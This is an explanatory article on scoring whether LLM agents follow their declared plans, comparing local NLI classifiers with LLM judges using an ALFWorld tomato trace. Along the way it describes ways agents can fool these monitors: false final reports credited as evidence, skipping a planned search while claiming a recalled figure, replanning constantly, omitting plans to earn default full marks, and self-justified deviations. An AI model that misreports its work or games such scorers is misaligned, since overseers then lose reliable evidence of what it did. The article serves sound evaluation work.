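# Did the agent carry out its plan? Scoring by local NLI models and by LLM judges

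## What is scored, by whom, and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses an action, an environment carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The environment may be a web browser, a code repository or a simulated house. Many agents write down a plan before they start or while they work. This declared plan helps whoever supervises the agent, but only if the agent follows it. To check this, someone has to compare the plan with the trace, the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and what the environment returned.

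A person can check whether an agent carried out its plan for ten runs, but hardly for ten thousand, so developers use automatic scorers, mostly of two kinds. A small natural-language inference (NLI) classifier estimates whether one text follows from another. An LLM judge is a large language model given written instructions for grading the trace. Whether either can replace a careful human reader has to be tested empirically, but the question has no clear meaning without a definition of what the reader is supposed to judge.

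An agent's success or failure does not show whether it carried out its plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that an agent can reach its goal by chance, by memorization or by a wasteful route, or fail while faithfully following a plan unsuited to the task.

### A tomato and twenty actions

The appendix to Oota and colleagues' paper prints a short trace, involving a tomato, that raises most of the difficulties. It comes from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. According to *Multi²* (2026), a paper on teams of LLM agents, the agent in ALFWorld reads a description of the room and the objects in view, answers with template commands ("go to", "take … from"), and succeeds only by completing the whole instruction. The agent in the trace used a set-up that Oota and colleagues call Plan+ReAct. The model first writes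 a plan, which stays in context during a ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the reply and repeats. Nothing in the loop forces the agent to follow the plan.

This plan has two alternative paths because the agent did not know where the tomato was. Each line below is a plan unit, a step one can check against the trace. The letters and numbers are labels for reference.

| Path A: tomato in the fridge | Path B: tomato on the countertop |
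|---|---|
| A1 go to the fridge | B1 go to the countertop |
| A2 open the fridge | B2 take the tomato |
| A3 take the tomato | B3 go to the microwave |
| A4 go to the microwave | B4 heat the tomato |
| A5 heat the tomato | B5 go to the garbage can |
| A6 go to the garbage can | B6 put the tomato in the garbage can |
| A7 put the tomato in the garbage can | |

Both paths end with a hot tomato in the garbage can, so that was presumably the instruction. The agent then took these 20 actions:

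| No. | Action | Plan unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the fridge | A1 |
| 2 | open the fridge | A2 |
| 3 | go to the countertop | B1 |
| 4 | take the tomato from the countertop | B2 |
| 5 | go to the microwave | B3 |
| 6 | open the microwave | none |
| 7 | put the tomato in the microwave | none |
| 8 | move the tomato to the microwave | none |
| 9 | heat the tomato with the microwave | B4? |
| 10–17 | close, open, examine, use, close and use the microwave; check the inventory; open the microwave | none |
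| 18 | take the tomato from the microwave | none |
| 19 | heat the tomato with the microwave | B4? |
| 20 | examine the tomato | none |

Oota and colleagues found that expert demonstrations of heat-and-place tasks average about six steps. This agent took 20 and never went to the garbage can.

The question marks appear because the appendix lists the actions without the environment's replies. An agent prompt in *Cortex* (2026) explains that ALFWorld answers an invalid command with "Nothing happened", so a listed action may have changed nothing. Action 9 is suspect because the agent had probably already put the tomato in the microwave by then. The ALFWorld instructions in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) have the agent take an object and then heat it, with no need to put it in the microwave, and those in *O3D* (2023) even tell the agent not to open the door.

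The agent's next actions suggest that its command failed. It opens and closes the microwave, examines it, and twice tries "use", which switches objects such as desk lamps on and off, according to the command list in *vSFT* (2026). It takes the tomato out again at action 18 and gives the heat command in its proper form at action 19. So the heating probably failed at action 9 and worked at action 19, but only the environment's replies could confirm this.

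### Four questions about one trace

"Did the agent carry out its plan?" can mean several things, and the tomato trace gives different answers to them.

Plan adherence is the share of plan units that the trace shows the agent completed. On path B, the agent completed B1 to B4 and skipped B5 and B6, so it scores four out of six, or 0.67. If neither heat command worked, the score drops to 0.50.

A careless scorer will give path A too much credit. The agent opened the fridge, evidently found no tomato, and left. But unit A3 reads only "take the tomato", with no mention of the fridge, so a scorer that checks each unit in isolation will credit A3 because of action 4, then A4 and A5 because of actions 5 and 19. The abandoned path then scores five of seven, or 0.71, which is more than the path the agent took. Plans with alternatives need a scoring rule set in advance. A sensible one is to score the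 path the agent ended up pursuing, and to write each unit so that it stands alone ("take the tomato from the fridge").

Oota and colleagues instruct their LLM judge to credit a planned unit only when concrete actions or observations show that the agent completed it. A mention in the agent's reasoning doesn't count, and the judge must not infer completion from the success of the task. Extra actions and retries don't lower the adherence score unless they replace or block a planned unit, so the agent's repeated attempts with the microwave leave its score unchanged.

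Order faithfulness is a separate measure of whether the agent carried out the units in the declared order. B1 to B4 match actions 3, 4, 5 and 19, so nothing on path B happened out of order. Oota and colleagues do not apply the measure to plans of this kind, because competing alternatives do not form a sequence. For ordinary plans, they use a rule-based program that pairs units with actions and counts the structure as maintained only if every scorable unit has a match in the declared order. Path B would fail this stricter test only because B5 and B6 have no match. The program also does not check whether an action had any effect, so it would accept action 9 as readily as action 19.

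The agent could also have completed every unit of path B in the wrong order. If it had carried the cold tomato to the garbage can, dropped it in, taken it out and only then heated it, every unit would appear in the trace and adherence would be 1, but the agent would be left holding the hot tomato.

Whether the agent solved the task depends on the final state of the house, not on the plan, and ALFWorld checks this without a judge. In this example the agent did not solve the task, assuming the plan reflects the instruction correctly. An agent that happened to find the tomato in the sink, heated it and threw it away would have solved the task without following either path. An agent can also stick strictly to a plan that does not solve what the user asked for, which is partly why *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores goal fulfilment and plan adherence separately.

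The last question is whether the agent's final report is true. Oota and colleagues ask the agent to end with a one-sentence factual summary in several of their ALFWorld set-ups, but the printed tomato trace has none, so the two examples here are hypothetical. "I heated the tomato and put it in the garbage can" would be false, while "I heated the tomato but did not reach the garbage can" would very likely be true. Adherence is four of six with either report, but a scorer that accepts the report as evidence will also credit B5 and B6 when given the false one, which rewards the agent for misreporting.

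### When the agent changes its plan

An agent may learn something partway through a task that makes its original plan no longer sensible. If the agent explicitly revises the remaining plan, Oota and colleagues have the judge measure later actions against the revised version and not penalize the agent for dropping the old units. Jia and colleagues likewise check the trace against each "planned (or replanned) step".

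The agent had declared both paths beforehand, so its move from the fridge to the countertop was not a revision. It would have revised the plan if it had sent a message after action 9 saying that it would now put the tomato back on the countertop. A new unit would then have replaced B5 and B6. If the agent just stops without sending a message, as it seems to have done here, B5 and B6 stay in the plan and count as missed.

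Scoring an agent against its current plan is fair but generous, because an agent that rewrites its plan often enough can hardly fail to follow it. In Oota and colleagues, the executor that may replan after every step reached perfect adherence on ALFWorld with all three models tested, but solved only 55 to 66 percent of the tasks. It therefore seems wise to record adherence to both the original and the current plan, and to assess separately whether the revision was justified. Jia and colleagues include that assessment under plan quality, where the judge looks at what triggered the new plan and whether the plan addresses it.

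### Who gives the score, and on whose machine

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The probability of entailment is called the entailment score. It should be high when the premise is "The agent took tomato 1 from countertop 1" and the hypothesis is "The agent took the tomato". The evaluator picks a threshold and counts a plan unit as carried out if its score is above that threshold.

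An LLM judge receives the goal, the plan, the trace and a rubric (written criteria and a scale), then writes an assessment that ends with a grade. Under the rubric of Oota and colleagues, the judge grades the whole trace from 0 (the execution does not meaningfully follow the plan) to 3 (the agent completed all or nearly all important units, with evidence). An NLI score for one unit therefore can't be compared directly with a judge's grade for a whole trace. Comparing them requires either converting one into the other or asking the judge about each unit separately.

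A human rater labels the same traces with the same rubric, and these labels are used to check an automatic scorer. Human labels are also open to dispute, since two people who judged 100 ALFWorld traces for Oota and colleagues disagreed on 29 of them.

Both NLI models and LLM judges can be local or hosted, although people often contrast a "local NLI model" with a "hosted LLM judge". A local model runs on the evaluator's own hardware, while a provider runs a hosted model and the evaluator reaches it over a network. Jia and colleagues mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary model that Anthropic offers only as a hosted service. The main judge in Oota and colleagues was Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model. Google publishes its parameters, so anyone with adequate hardware can run it locally.

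A model's type determines how it turns text into a score, and its location determines who else sees the trace and whether scoring needs a network connection. A test that compares a small local NLI model with a large hosted LLM varies type, size and location at once. If the LLM is more accurate, that isn't a reason to prefer hosted models, and if it is slower, the network may account for part of the delay.

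### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to check a scorer is to count how often it matches the human rater. The trouble is that two raters who label at random will match quite often too, especially if both say "carried out" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here is an invented example with 100 plan units:

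| | Scorer: carried out | Scorer: not carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: carried out | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Human: not carried out | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The human and the scorer agree on 60 + 20 of the 100 units, so observed agreement is 0.80. The human labels 65 percent of units "carried out" and the scorer 75 percent. Random labels at those rates would agree on 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575 of the units. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53. The two human raters in Oota and colleagues agreed on 71 percent of traces with a kappa of 0.35, which implies a chance agreement of roughly 0.55. Kappa also depends on how unbalanced the labels are, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

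Precision is the share of the scorer's positive labels that are correct. If "carried out" is the positive label, precision in the table is 60 of 75, or 0.80. Recall is the share of truly positive units that the scorer labels positive, here 60 of 65, or 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.86, and it is high only when both are high.

These three measures need yes-or-no labels, so they require a threshold on the scores. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the raw scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. If two completed units score 0.9 and 0.4 and two uncompleted ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the completed unit scores higher in three of the four pairs, and AUROC is 0.75. A scorer can rank items well and still label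 them badly if the threshold is poorly chosen.

Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which label counts as positive, and published work differs on this. Jia and colleagues count errors as positives because their judges are meant to find faults. If "not carried out" is the positive label in the table above, precision stays at 0.80 but recall falls from 0.92 to 0.57, because the scorer missed 15 of the 35 units that the agent did not carry out.

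## How a local NLI model scores a plan

An agent's trace can run to thousands of words, much of it commands and program output, so an NLI model cannot score it directly. The evaluator turns the plan into hypotheses and the trace into premises, scores the pairs, and combines the scores into one number. Most of this procedure comes from research on checking summaries.

### Origins in summary checking

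A summary is factually consistent if everything in it follows from the document. One early test gave an NLI model the whole document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and reached only 52 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to the length of the texts, since NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model gives a probability of 0.91 that a document entails a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supports the third sentence.

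Laban and colleagues instead score every document sentence against every summary sentence. The same example then gives these entailment scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
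| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest score in each column measures how well the best-matching document sentence supports that summary sentence. The mean of the three is 0.67, and the third score is low because no document sentence supports the third summary sentence well. To score a plan, the evaluator puts records of the agent's actions in the rows and plan units in the columns.

*TRUE* (2022) tested NLI scoring on 11 datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase. It counts a claim as inconsistent if the source text either refutes it or is neutral towards it. Plans need the same rule because an omitted step usually produces "neutral". If the agent never went to the garbage can, the trace normally contains no statement that it didn't go.

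Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, took NLI to step-by-step reasoning, which looks more like a plan, but their NLI formulas use only the probability of contradiction. One of them is:

consistency with the source = 1 − (highest contradiction probability over all pairs of a reasoning step and a source sentence)

Applied to a plan, this formula would give a silently skipped step a good score. It could also penalize a step that the agent completed. For example, the environment may report that the fridge is closed when the agent arrives, which seems to contradict "The fridge is open" even if the agent opens it later.

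To find missing steps, Golovneva and colleagues use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compare each step of a reference solution with the generated steps and report the worst match. This method doesn't transfer well to plans either, because "The agent went to the microwave" and "The agent went to the garbage can" are similar sentences about different events. A plan scorer should therefore use the probability of entailment.

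### From plan units to hypotheses

A plan consists of instructions, and an instruction is neither true nor false. The evaluator rewrites each unit as a past-tense statement, so "heat the tomato" becomes "The agent heated the tomato". Path B of the tomato plan gives six hypotheses:

- B1: The agent went to the countertop.
- B2: The agent took the tomato from the countertop.
- B3: The agent went to the microwave.
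- B4: The agent heated the tomato.
- B5: The agent went to the garbage can.
- B6: The agent put the tomato in the garbage can.

B2 now names the countertop, which the original unit left out.

Other plans need more work. Oota and colleagues print another plan, for placing two pillows on a sofa, in which one unit reads "Go to that location and take the pillow." "That location" has no meaning outside the plan. The unit also joins two acts, which ALFWorld records separately, so no single record entails the whole sentence. Laban and colleagues describe the same difficulty with summary sentences that merge several document sentences. The evaluator can split the unit or let a premise cover two or three consecutive records.

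The first unit of the pillow plan tells the agent to look around and locate a pillow. Oota and colleagues' rule-based checker treats units without an executable action as unscorable, and an NLI scorer should probably do the same so that the agent doesn't lose credit for a step that leaves no record.

Jia and colleagues distinguish an agent that used another tool for a planned step from one that skipped the step. A unit that names the planned tool doesn't capture this difference. Suppose the plan was to search the web, but the agent queried a local database. The model would label "The agent searched the web" neutral, as it would if the agent had done nothing. A second hypothesis that describes only the purpose, such as "The agent looked up the population of Lyon", separates the two cases.

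### From actions to premises

The premises should state what happened, which is not always what the agent commanded. This is fairly easy in *ALFWorld*, where each successful action gets a fixed reply, such as "You heat the tomato 1 with the microwave 1", and a failed one gets only "Nothing happens" (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). A short program can replace "You" with "The agent" and store each command with its reply as one record.

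A program that turns commands into sentences can easily leave out the environment's reply. Suppose the agent's command at action 9 fails and the environment replies "Nothing happens". If the program writes "The agent heated tomato 1 with microwave 1", the NLI model will correctly find that this premise entails B4. A better threshold can't fix this, because the premise is false. The record should read "The agent tried to heat tomato 1 with microwave 1. Nothing happened."

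The program should copy the reply rather than infer it from the simulation's rules. *WALL-E* (2024), a paper on learning an environment's rules, includes a rule that "heat" fails if the agent is not holding the item to be heated. Under that rule, action 9 failed if the tomato was already in the microwave. The corresponding rule in *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) also mentions whether the object is in the tool, and may allow heating the object there.

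The pillow trace is a clearer case. The agent takes one pillow at action 3 and tries to take the second at action 4. According to *WALL-E*, "take" fails when the agent is already holding something, and the agent comes back for the second pillow at action 10. A scorer that ignored the replies would probably credit the second pick-up six actions too early.

Replies to later actions can also help. The agent ends the tomato trace by examining the tomato, and Shridhar and colleagues list "This is a hot/cold/clean {obj}" as one reply to that action. "This is a hot tomato" would confirm that the heating worked, but not which attempt heated the tomato.

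The premises should exclude the agent's own messages, its plan, and its final report. "I will now put the tomato in the garbage can" does not entail "The agent put the tomato in the garbage can", because the agent may not do what it said it would. An ideal NLI model would label this pair "neutral", but a weaker one may label it "entailment" because the two sentences share so many words. Including the plan is even riskier, since the evaluator wrote the hypotheses from it.

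An evaluator can explain all this to an LLM. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses an LLM verifier whose prompt states that a step marked as pending has not happened and that the assistant's hypotheses are not factual evidence. A standard NLI model takes only a premise and a hypothesis, not instructions, so a program has to remove unsuitable text, such as pending steps, beforehand. For agents that write code, the program should take its records from the log of executed calls, because code can prepare a task string without ever calling the tool, a case Jia and colleagues warn judges about.

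Many tools return tables, error logs or raw data that no sentence template covers. *RunAgent* (2026), a system for carrying out plans written in ordinary language, has an LLM summarize each step's output in plain text without adding inferences. Such summaries would be suitable premises, but they bring an LLM back into the pipeline, and any mistake in a summary becomes a false premise.

### Three probabilities for each pair

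The NLI model processes the premise and hypothesis together and produces one raw number, z, for each of the three labels. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = exp(z_entailment) / [exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_neutral) + exp(z_contradiction)]

The other two probabilities have the same denominator. Kolena's *Contradiction Score*, a page of software documentation, gives real outputs from a small NLI model for the premise "The duck crossed the road":

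| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal crossed the road | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| The duck crossed my path | 0.096 | 0.893 | 0.011 |
| The duck did not cross the road | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

The second hypothesis resembles an omitted plan step because the premise describes a related event but does not establish that this one happened. Its contradiction probability is 0.011, so a scorer that checked only for contradictions would pass it.

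The order of the three outputs varies between models. Kolena's model puts entailment second, while *DeBERTa Large fine tuned on ANLI* (Mashiach) describes a 2026 model that puts neutral second. A script written for Kolena's order would read the newer model's neutral probability as its entailment score and credit most of the steps that the agent omitted. Running one pair with an obvious answer, such as the duck and the animal, will catch the mistake.

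### From probabilities to an adherence score

Suppose the trace has m records and the plan has n units. Let E(i, j) be the entailment score with record i as the premise and unit j as the hypothesis. The score for unit j is the highest entailment score that any record gives it:

s(j) = max over i of E(i, j)

With a threshold t, plan adherence is then:

adherence = (number of units with s(j) > t) / n

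The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation, which uses a threshold of 0.5. They assume that the heating failed at action 9 and worked at action 19.

| Unit | Best-matching record | Entailment score (invented) | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 went to the countertop | 3 | 0.97 | yes |
| B2 took the tomato from the countertop | 4 | 0.98 | yes |
| B3 went to the microwave | 5 | 0.97 | yes |
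| B4 heated the tomato | 19 | 0.98 | yes |
| B5 went to the garbage can | 5 | 0.03 | no |
| B6 put the tomato in the garbage can | 8 | 0.04 | no |

Four of six units pass, so adherence is 0.67, the same as in the count by hand.

The simpler of the two methods in *SummaC* averages the raw scores without a threshold, which here gives 0.66. This is close to the result with a threshold only because the invented scores are all near 0 or 1. If all six units scored 0.6, the average would be 0.6, but adherence at a threshold of 0.5 would be 1. Since adherence is the share of units completed, it makes more sense to apply the threshold first.

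*TRUE* suggests taking the minimum score instead of the average to catch a text in which only a small part is wrong, though this also rejects more good texts. For a plan, the minimum shows whether the agent completed every unit. Here it is 0.03, so the agent did not complete at least one unit.

The threshold should come from labelled examples. *TRUE* picks the one that maximizes this quantity:

√(true positive rate × (1 − false positive rate))

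In the earlier invented table of 100 plan units, the scorer found 60 of the 65 units that the agent carried out, a true positive rate of 0.923. It wrongly credited 15 of the 35 that the agent did not carry out, so its true negative rate is 20/35, or 0.571. The geometric mean of the two rates is √(0.923 × 0.571), or about 0.73. The evaluator repeats the calculation at other thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest value. Laban and colleagues select a separate threshold for each dataset, so a threshold that works for household tasks may well be wrong for coding.

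### Long traces and false matches

Many NLI models accept at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments) for the two texts combined. A single ALFWorld record fits easily, but a web page or a source file may not.

citeformer, a software library that uses NLI to check whether sources support citations, offers a standard solution. It can cut a long premise into windows of 400 tokens, starting a new one every 300 tokens so that neighbouring windows overlap by 100. For a trace of L tokens, where L is more than 400, the number of windows is:

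W = 1 + (L − 400) / 300, rounded up

A trace of 15,000 tokens therefore needs 50 windows. With this option off, the library truncates the text, so a step recorded near the end would look omitted. The window size also has to suit the model. Mashiach's model was trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, and its model card recommends the same limit for inference.

Cutting at fixed intervals can separate a command from its reply, so that "The agent tried to heat tomato 1" falls at the end of one window and "Nothing happened" at the start of the next. The overlap reduces this risk but does not remove it. Filling each window with whole records is better. If one reply is too long for a window, the program can repeat the command at the start of each piece and add a short status line showing whether the call succeeded.

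Taking the highest score over many windows creates a more serious problem, because every window is another chance for an omitted step to find a false match. If each window has a false-match rate f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^W

With a false-match rate of 1 percent per window and 50 windows, the chance that the scorer wrongly credits an omitted unit is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5 percent. For two omitted units, such as B5 and B6, the chance that it wrongly credits at least one is about 63 percent. Keeping the risk for a single omitted unit at 5 percent would require a false-match rate of about 0.1 percent per window.

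The independence assumption is crude. The scorer will tend to make the same mistakes on overlapping windows, which lowers the combined risk of crediting a skipped step, but it is probably wrong more often than average on windows that mention the right objects. The risk still grows with the length of the trace, so a comparison may favour an agent that wanders around for 200 actions over one that gives up after ten.

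citeformer leaves windows off by default for this reason, and advises raising the threshold from 0.5 to between 0.7 and 0.8 when they are on. A higher threshold will also miss some steps that the agent did complete.

Laban and colleagues' second method uses the whole distribution of scores instead of only the highest. It sorts the scores for each summary sentence into 50 bins, and a small trained layer converts the counts into one score. This worked better on summaries, but I don't expect it to solve the problem for plans without changes, because a step that the agent completed once may leave one high score among many low ones, and so may a false match.

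A simple rule can remove many comparisons before the model runs. Only a "go to" action can complete B5, and the tomato trace has three of them among its 20 actions. If each action has a 1 percent chance of a false match, checking three actions instead of 20 cuts the risk of at least one false match from about 18 percent to 3 percent.

Encoders with longer inputs, such as ModernBERT, reduce the number of windows, but a model that accepts a long text may still judge it badly. *TRUE* found that the three best methods it tested all did worse once the source text passed 200 tokens. The effect of length seems to depend on the training data. Using the simpler *SummaC* method, Laban and colleagues gave a model trained on one standard NLI dataset short blocks instead of whole texts, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) rose from 56.4 to 71.2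 percent. When the model was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, the same change made almost no difference (72.1 against 72.5 percent).

These results are weak evidence about traces of 15,000 tokens, because the average example in the *TRUE* benchmark is generally shorter than 512 tokens (*Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, 2023).

### Checking the order

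The obvious way to check order faithfulness is to take the best-matching record for each unit and see whether the positions rise. In the illustrative table the positions are 3, 4, 5 and 19, so the plan passes this check.

This method breaks easily when an action occurs twice. Suppose the evaluator had written B2 loosely as "The agent took the tomato". Both record 4, where the agent takes the tomato from the countertop, and record 18, where the agent takes it out of the microwave, would match. If record 18 scored 0.981 and record 4 scored 0.979, the positions would be 3, 18, 5 and 19, and the agent would seem to have broken the order because of a difference of 0.002.

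The remedy is to keep every match above the threshold and look for a rising sequence among them. Oota and colleagues' rule-based checker does this with dynamic programming, which builds the best overall match from the best matches of shorter parts. A standard version works with NLI scores too. Let M(i, j) be 1 if record i matches unit j and 0 otherwise, and let D(i, j) be the largest number of the first j units that can match the first i records in order. D is 0 when either number is 0, and otherwise:

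D(i, j) = max[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) + M(i, j)]

The first two options skip a record or a unit, and the third pairs them. For the tomato trace, D(20, 6) is 4. Under Oota and colleagues' strict rule, an ordinary plan of six units would need a D of 6. The evaluator can also compare D with the number of units that have any match. That number is also 4 here, so the agent skipped units but did nothing out of order.

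The formula also uses each record only once. The pillow plan requires the agent to take a pillow twice, and both units might become "The agent took a pillow". If the formula instead took the highest score for each unit, a single pick-up could count for both.

Checking the order of steps requires one record per premise. A 400-token window might contain both the heating and the trip to the garbage can, and the window's position would not show which came first.

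For fixed workflows, a program can check the order of tool calls without matching them to a plan. *How to evaluate intent without using LLMs recursively*, an undated blog post by greenabstracts, describes a finite-state machine that lists which tool calls may follow which and flags every other transition. This suits a company's refund procedure better than a plan the agent writes for each task.

### Training on action records

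An NLI model that was not trained on action logs may misread even a well-prepared one. When Laban and colleagues compared training sets, SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, gave the weakest results on news summaries. Logs of tool calls are arguably even further from ordinary NLI data than news summaries are.

There seems to be little published work on scoring plans with a local NLI model. citeformer applies NLI to citations, while the recent systems closest to plan checking, including those of Oota and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, prompt an LLM. greenabstracts claims that some vendors fine-tune small encoders on examples of aligned and misaligned inputs, but names no vendor and reports no results. Such a classifier would also differ from the procedure described here because it scores the whole input instead of comparing each plan unit with a record.

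An evaluator can fine-tune an NLI model on pairs of records and plan units, labelled by whether the record shows that the agent completed the unit. VitaminC offers a good pattern for building the pairs. Its annotators started from two versions of a Wikipedia sentence and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes, so a model has to detect the small difference between the versions to label both correctly. For agents, the two versions could be records of the same command, one with a successful reply and one with the reply "Nothing happens". Only the first would entail "The agent heated the tomato".

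ALFWorld could supply thousands of these pairs with little effort, because the simulator tracks every object's state. The training set should also include intentions, near misses such as the microwave in place of the garbage can, and replies that report a partial success. A model fine-tuned only on ALFWorld may learn only that "Nothing happens" means failure, which would not help it judge a shell command that fails with an error code or a web form that reloads without saving. The evaluator would need new labelled records for each kind of environment.

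## How an LLM judge scores a plan

An LLM judge can work with a plan and a trace in roughly the form the agent left them. The evaluator writes instructions in ordinary language instead of turning plan units into hypotheses and records into premises. The judge generates its assessment as text, ending with a grade. Unlike an entailment score, the grade isn't a probability, and it depends on how the model interprets the instructions.

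### The judge in the GPA framework

The Goal-Plan-Action (GPA) framework of Jia and colleagues has a separate judge for each kind of agent failure, including one for plan adherence. Each judge's prompt has two parts. The generic part defines the metric and is the same for every agent. The custom part describes the particular agent and includes one or two human-labelled examples and a template for the answer.

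The judge first has to find the plan. Under the framework's plan quality prompt, the first section labelled PLAN is the original plan, and any later one is a replan. If no section has that label, the judge may infer the plan from the agent's thinking or a to-do list. If it finds no plan there either, it must answer "I cannot find a plan." It may not fill gaps in the plan from what the agent did. This last rule is even more important when judging adherence, because a plan reconstructed from the agent's actions will always match them.

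One trace can contain several plans. Jia and colleagues' main test set comes from a research system in which a manager agent writes a plan and delegates work to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan, takes up to four steps and then refines the plan. The custom instructions describe this hierarchy and require the judge to cite the relevant span (one logged operation, such as a model call or a tool call) for each observation.

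The judge then compares the trace with each planned step. For the tomato plan, it should find actions to cite for B1 to B4 and none for B5 and B6.

A harder example comes from the research traces, where an agent planned to check a statistic with its search tool. Instead it wrote that it recalled a figure from Girls Who Code showing that women's share of computer scientists fell from 37 to 24 percent over three decades, and it answered "30 years". Jia and colleagues list this as a failure of logical consistency, but the agent also skipped a planned step. The trace contains a plausible result but no search, so a judge that looks for results instead of actions would miss the omission.

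When the agent replans, the judge scores it against the new steps. In another of Jia and colleagues' examples, the agent failed to carry out steps 1 and 2, then issued an "updated" plan identical to the old one. Since the new plan includes both steps, the agent still has to complete them. If the agent had dropped them, a judge using only the latest plan would have had no reason to check for them.

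The judge finally gives a score from 0 to 3. Jia and colleagues define 0 and 3 strictly but 1 and 2 loosely, to keep the scale flexible. In their logical consistency prompt, the judge restates the criteria and sets out its evidence step by step before it gives the score, so the evidence is already in context when the model generates the number.

### Separating adherence from success

Oota and colleagues adapted the adherence judge so that neither a solved task nor a clever plan could raise the adherence score. They require evidence for each unit regardless of the outcome, and they score plan quality separately. An agent that follows a bad plan exactly should therefore get a 3 for adherence and a low score for plan quality.

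They also checked order with their rule-based program instead of the judge. Few long plans pass a strict check. In their ALFWorld runs with Plan+ReAct, 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five units passed, depending on the model, compared with only 5 to 21 percent of plans with six or seven. A plan fails if even one unit is missing, so these figures don't show how often agents change the order. But a judge that included the same check in its grade would mark down most of the longer plans, including many that the agent had nearly completed.

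### Two careful readers, two grades

The tomato trace clearly falls between the two ends of Oota and colleagues' scale, but it isn't obvious whether it should get a 1 or a 2.

One reader might give it a 2, because the agent completed four of the six units on path B, in order, and the rubric doesn't penalize its struggle with the microwave. Another might give it a 1, because the rest of the plan was leading up to the two missing units. The top grade depends on the "important" units, which supports the second reader, but the rubric doesn't rank the units.

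The readers could also disagree about what to count. If both paths count as the plan, the agent completed 6 of 13 units (A1, A2 and B1 to B4), which gives a score of 0.46 instead of 0.67.

Dividing the grade by 3 to get a score between 0 and 1 turns the two readers' grades into 0.33 and 0.67, although neither reader has misread the trace. When Jia and colleagues compared their judges with people, however, they merged grades 1 and 2 for one of their accuracy measures, so these two readers would count as agreeing.

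A better rubric would specify which path to score and define the middle grades by the share of completed units, for example 1 for less than half and 2 for at least half. It could also list any units the agent must complete to score above 1. The evaluator still has to decide how important the garbage can is, but only once, before anyone scores the traces.

### DeepEval, TruLens and nous-judge

Developers can also use ready-made judges. DeepEval, a library for testing LLM applications, has a metric described in *Plan Adherence*. By default, an LLM extracts the task and the plan from the trace, and an LLM then scores how well the execution steps match them. TruLens, a similar library described in *Agentic Evaluations*, has six evaluators with the same names as GPA judges. Nous, a framework for evaluating agents, has a judge in its nous-judge package with a prompt of only a few lines.

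| Judge | What it receives | Result | Treatment of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oota and colleagues | goal, plan and trace | one grade from 0 to 3 | separate rule-based check |
| DeepEval (default) | extracted task and plan, execution steps | one score from 0 to 1 | no separate rule |
| TruLens | full record of thinking, planning and actions | one score per trace | penalty for "unauthorized reordering" |
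| nous-judge | agent's messages and a summary of tool calls | one score from 0 to 1 | no rule in the prompt |

All four score the whole run. Some also give reasons, but none returns a separate verdict for each plan unit, so an evaluator can't recompute the score under a different rule. If a run gets 0.6, the evaluator has to read the explanation to find out whether the agent skipped a step or did two steps in the wrong order.

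TruLens also penalizes skipped steps and "undocumented deviations". This implies that documented deviations are acceptable, which suits an agent that replans for good reason. But it also lets the agent's own messages strongly influence the score. If the tomato agent had written "I will skip the garbage can because the tomato is now hot", a lenient judge might accept the deviation as documented, even though the reason is poor.

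The nous-judge design can hide failed actions. In the package's own tests, the summary of tool calls lists the calls and their arguments but not the environment's replies. With such a summary, the tomato agent's heat command at action 9 would look the same whether or not it worked. The summary is also optional, and without it the judge must rely on the agent's messages alone.

### Full marks for having no plan

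If DeepEval finds no statement that defines or implies a plan, the run passes by default with a score of 1. The nous-judge prompt has the same rule, under the name "benefit of the doubt". The rule is defensible for one run, since an agent can't break a plan it never made, but it distorts an average over many runs.

Let p be the share of runs without a plan and a the average score of the rest. The reported average is then:

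reported average = p + (1 − p) × a

Suppose agent X states a plan in 60 of 100 runs and averages 0.60 on those. The 40 runs without a plan each score 1, so its reported average is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.76. Agent Y states a plan in every run and averages 0.70. Y follows its plans better, but X gets the higher score. Selecting or training agents on this metric would reward them for not stating plans.

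According to DeepEval's documentation, an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace doesn't include the agent's reasoning. If a developer switches to a model provider that hides the reasoning, plans may disappear from the log and the average score may rise, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

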